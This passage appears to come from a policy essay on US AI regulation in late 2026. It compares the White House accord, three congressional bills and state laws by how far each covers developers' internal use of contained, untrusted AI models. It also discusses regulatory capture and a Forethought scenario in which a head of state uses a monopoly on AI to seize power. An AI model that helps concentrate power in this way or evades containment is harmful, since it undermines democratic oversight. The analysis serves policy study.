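The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to do so and to set up internal safety teams by the same date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will thus start work before they have a common standard, and how much they examine internal research will depend on that standard. An auditor who finds a problem under a voluntary accord can report it but can't make the company stop.

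Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much of a developer's own research they would cover.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer could comply and still use its best model internally for as long as it liked. If approval took months, the act could even strengthen step 2 by prolonging the developer's exclusive use of the model.

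The FRONTIER Act is milder. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which combined independent audits and incident reports with duties that varied by developer size. Hashim and colleagues call Representative Lori Trahan's revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

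The SAFE AI Act is the bill most relevant to containment. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

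This is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses step 3. In Tadepalli's model, reserving a fifth of research tasks for people rules out a lasting explosion, and CAISI could set such a requirement. But depending on its details, a limit on the speed of progress could also protect the leader, as could the joint slowdowns discussed earlier.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That would give them a stronger reason to contain their models, which is good for safety but would not reduce a developer's lead over its competitors.

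Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. In the earlier worked example, the only developer using a contained model gained 2.4 months of ordinary research on its rival every month, or about 43 months of research over those 18 months.

| Proposal or rule | Step it weakens | Who enforces it | Main cost or gap | Status in December 2026 | Covers internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
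| Duty to sell internal models | 2 | Regulator with inspectors | Spreads untrusted models | Not law | Yes |
| Supervised access for outside bodies | 4 and 5 | Regulator or contract | More possible leaks; rivals stay behind | Voluntary examples only | Yes |
| Law-following models and checks on executives | 4 | Company, with outside auditors | Slower work; training may fail on an untrusted model | Not law | Yes |
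| Several suppliers for critical systems | 4 | Government buyers | Some systems use a weaker model | Each buyer's choice | No |
| Independent boards | 4 | Company's own rules | Board may favour a growing lead | Voluntary, as at Anthropic | Yes |
| One joint public project | 2, among companies | Government | Concentrates power in the project | Not law | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 5 | Attorney general | Small penalties; ignores capability leads | In force | Partly, through confidential summaries |
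| New York's RAISE Act | 5 | Financial regulator and attorney general | No audits or whistleblower protection | In force from January 2027 | Partly, as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 5 | State emergency agency and attorney general | Auditors check the developer's own promises | Law; audits from 2028 | Partly, including through audits |
| White House accord | 5 | Nobody can compel compliance | No common standard until 2027 | Voluntary | Depends on the standards |
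| FRONTIER Act | 5 | Commerce Department | No binding safety standards | Bill | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | 5, for released models | Commerce Department | May prolong exclusive internal use | Bill | Mainly release |
| SAFE AI Act | 3 and 5 | Commerce Department | 18-month wait; more power for officials | Discussion draft | Yes |

### Whether the rules protect the largest firms

Critics of safety regulation often object that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Compliance, like containment, has fixed costs that burden small firms most. Large companies also help write the rules. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three state laws.

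In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. He concluded that business interests had prevailed over safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The thresholds are similar to those in the state laws, so they aren't evidence of special treatment. Putting a single agency in charge would matter more, because a company would need to influence only that agency.

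In this episode, Anthropic's critics thought its rules were too light, whereas the usual version of the objection is that leading firms want heavy rules that small rivals can't afford. Light rules can also protect a leader if they leave its internal research alone and take the place of stronger ones. Whether a rule would burden the leader at all is therefore a better test for capture than how heavy the rule is. A cap on the growth of capabilities would probably bind the leader first, while a duty to publish a framework it had already written would add almost no burden.

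All three states try to spare small firms by setting the threshold for most duties at $500 million in yearly revenue. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. These exemptions answer much of the objection about cost, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that was funded by investors and never sold its best model could have almost no revenue. It would still have to report critical incidents if it had trained a frontier model, but it wouldn't have to send anyone summaries of its internal risks. The five-step argument is about this kind of developer, and a threshold based on computing spending would cover it.

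Publicly funded containment tools would deal with the cost in another way. In the earlier example, a developer had to spend more than $2 billion a year on computing before containment paid for itself, because of $200 million in fixed costs. If the public paid those costs, containment would be worth having for a developer of any size, since the 15% gain would exceed the 5% spent on monitoring. Rivals could then use their own untrusted models safely, which would weaken step 2. (An antitrust exemption for sharing containment methods would do some of the same work.)

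None of the laws or bills described here is known to fund such tools. The closest is CalCompute, a public computing cluster that a 14-member group is to plan by January 2027 under California's law, if the legislature provides the money. It would supply computing power and staff to run it, but researchers would still need their own containment. Free containment tools would lead more organisations to run untrusted models, and a fault in a shared tool would affect all its users at once.

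### Power for the government

A government strong enough to restrain a leading developer could misuse that strength. 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of AI companies might make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

Forethought describes how this might happen. A head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new agency, and gains sole access to a huge AI workforce. He uses it to help his party win elections by landslides, watch the population, and select opponents for prosecution. He then uses a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency rule, and eventually replaces the legislature. Many people would welcome the first step, the new agency, as regulation. The three state laws would offer little protection because they exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic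 risk.

The power to block models is dangerous even without a coup. Officials could delay a critic's model and quickly approve an ally's, giving the ally a lead unrelated to better containment. Companies already have reason to take this seriously, since the government had two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026. Rules that cover internal deployment are more intrusive, because the officials who enforce them would learn about every developer's research. So the rules that do most to prevent a secret corporate lead would also be the most useful to an ambitious president.

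The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes this worse. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. During that time, a court would have few detailed standards for deciding whether an order was fair.

Who tests the models also matters. Under SAFE AI, government employees would do it, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would use independent verification organisations. With independent testers, an official who wanted to block a harmless model would have to contradict an outside expert. But private testers may be lenient if they rely on developers for work. Illinois forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer there can still hire a different auditor the following year.

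Amodei doubts that society can safely entrust very capable AI entirely to either companies or governments. He suggests limiting the power to block models to a few named risks, and giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A developer contesting an order would normally have this already. Such access would be hard to arrange for an ordinary citizen if the government were using an untrusted model that only a few institutions could contain.

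Other safeguards divide knowledge and authority. Forethought proposes that developers tell legislators from all major parties, as well as the executive branch, about their internal models, and that contracts let both the company and the government veto dangerous projects. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single government controls all the computing power. Telling legislators seems especially useful for contained models, because otherwise only the developer's executives and a president who wanted to use the model might know about it.

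A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a leader would find some of them hard to abolish alone, because other powerful people would lose out. It also argues that even the powerful have good reason to support limits if they don't know who will end up able to seize control. That reason weakens once a developer is clearly ahead or a president already controls the best models, so the limits will be easiest to agree on while the leading developers are only weeks apart.
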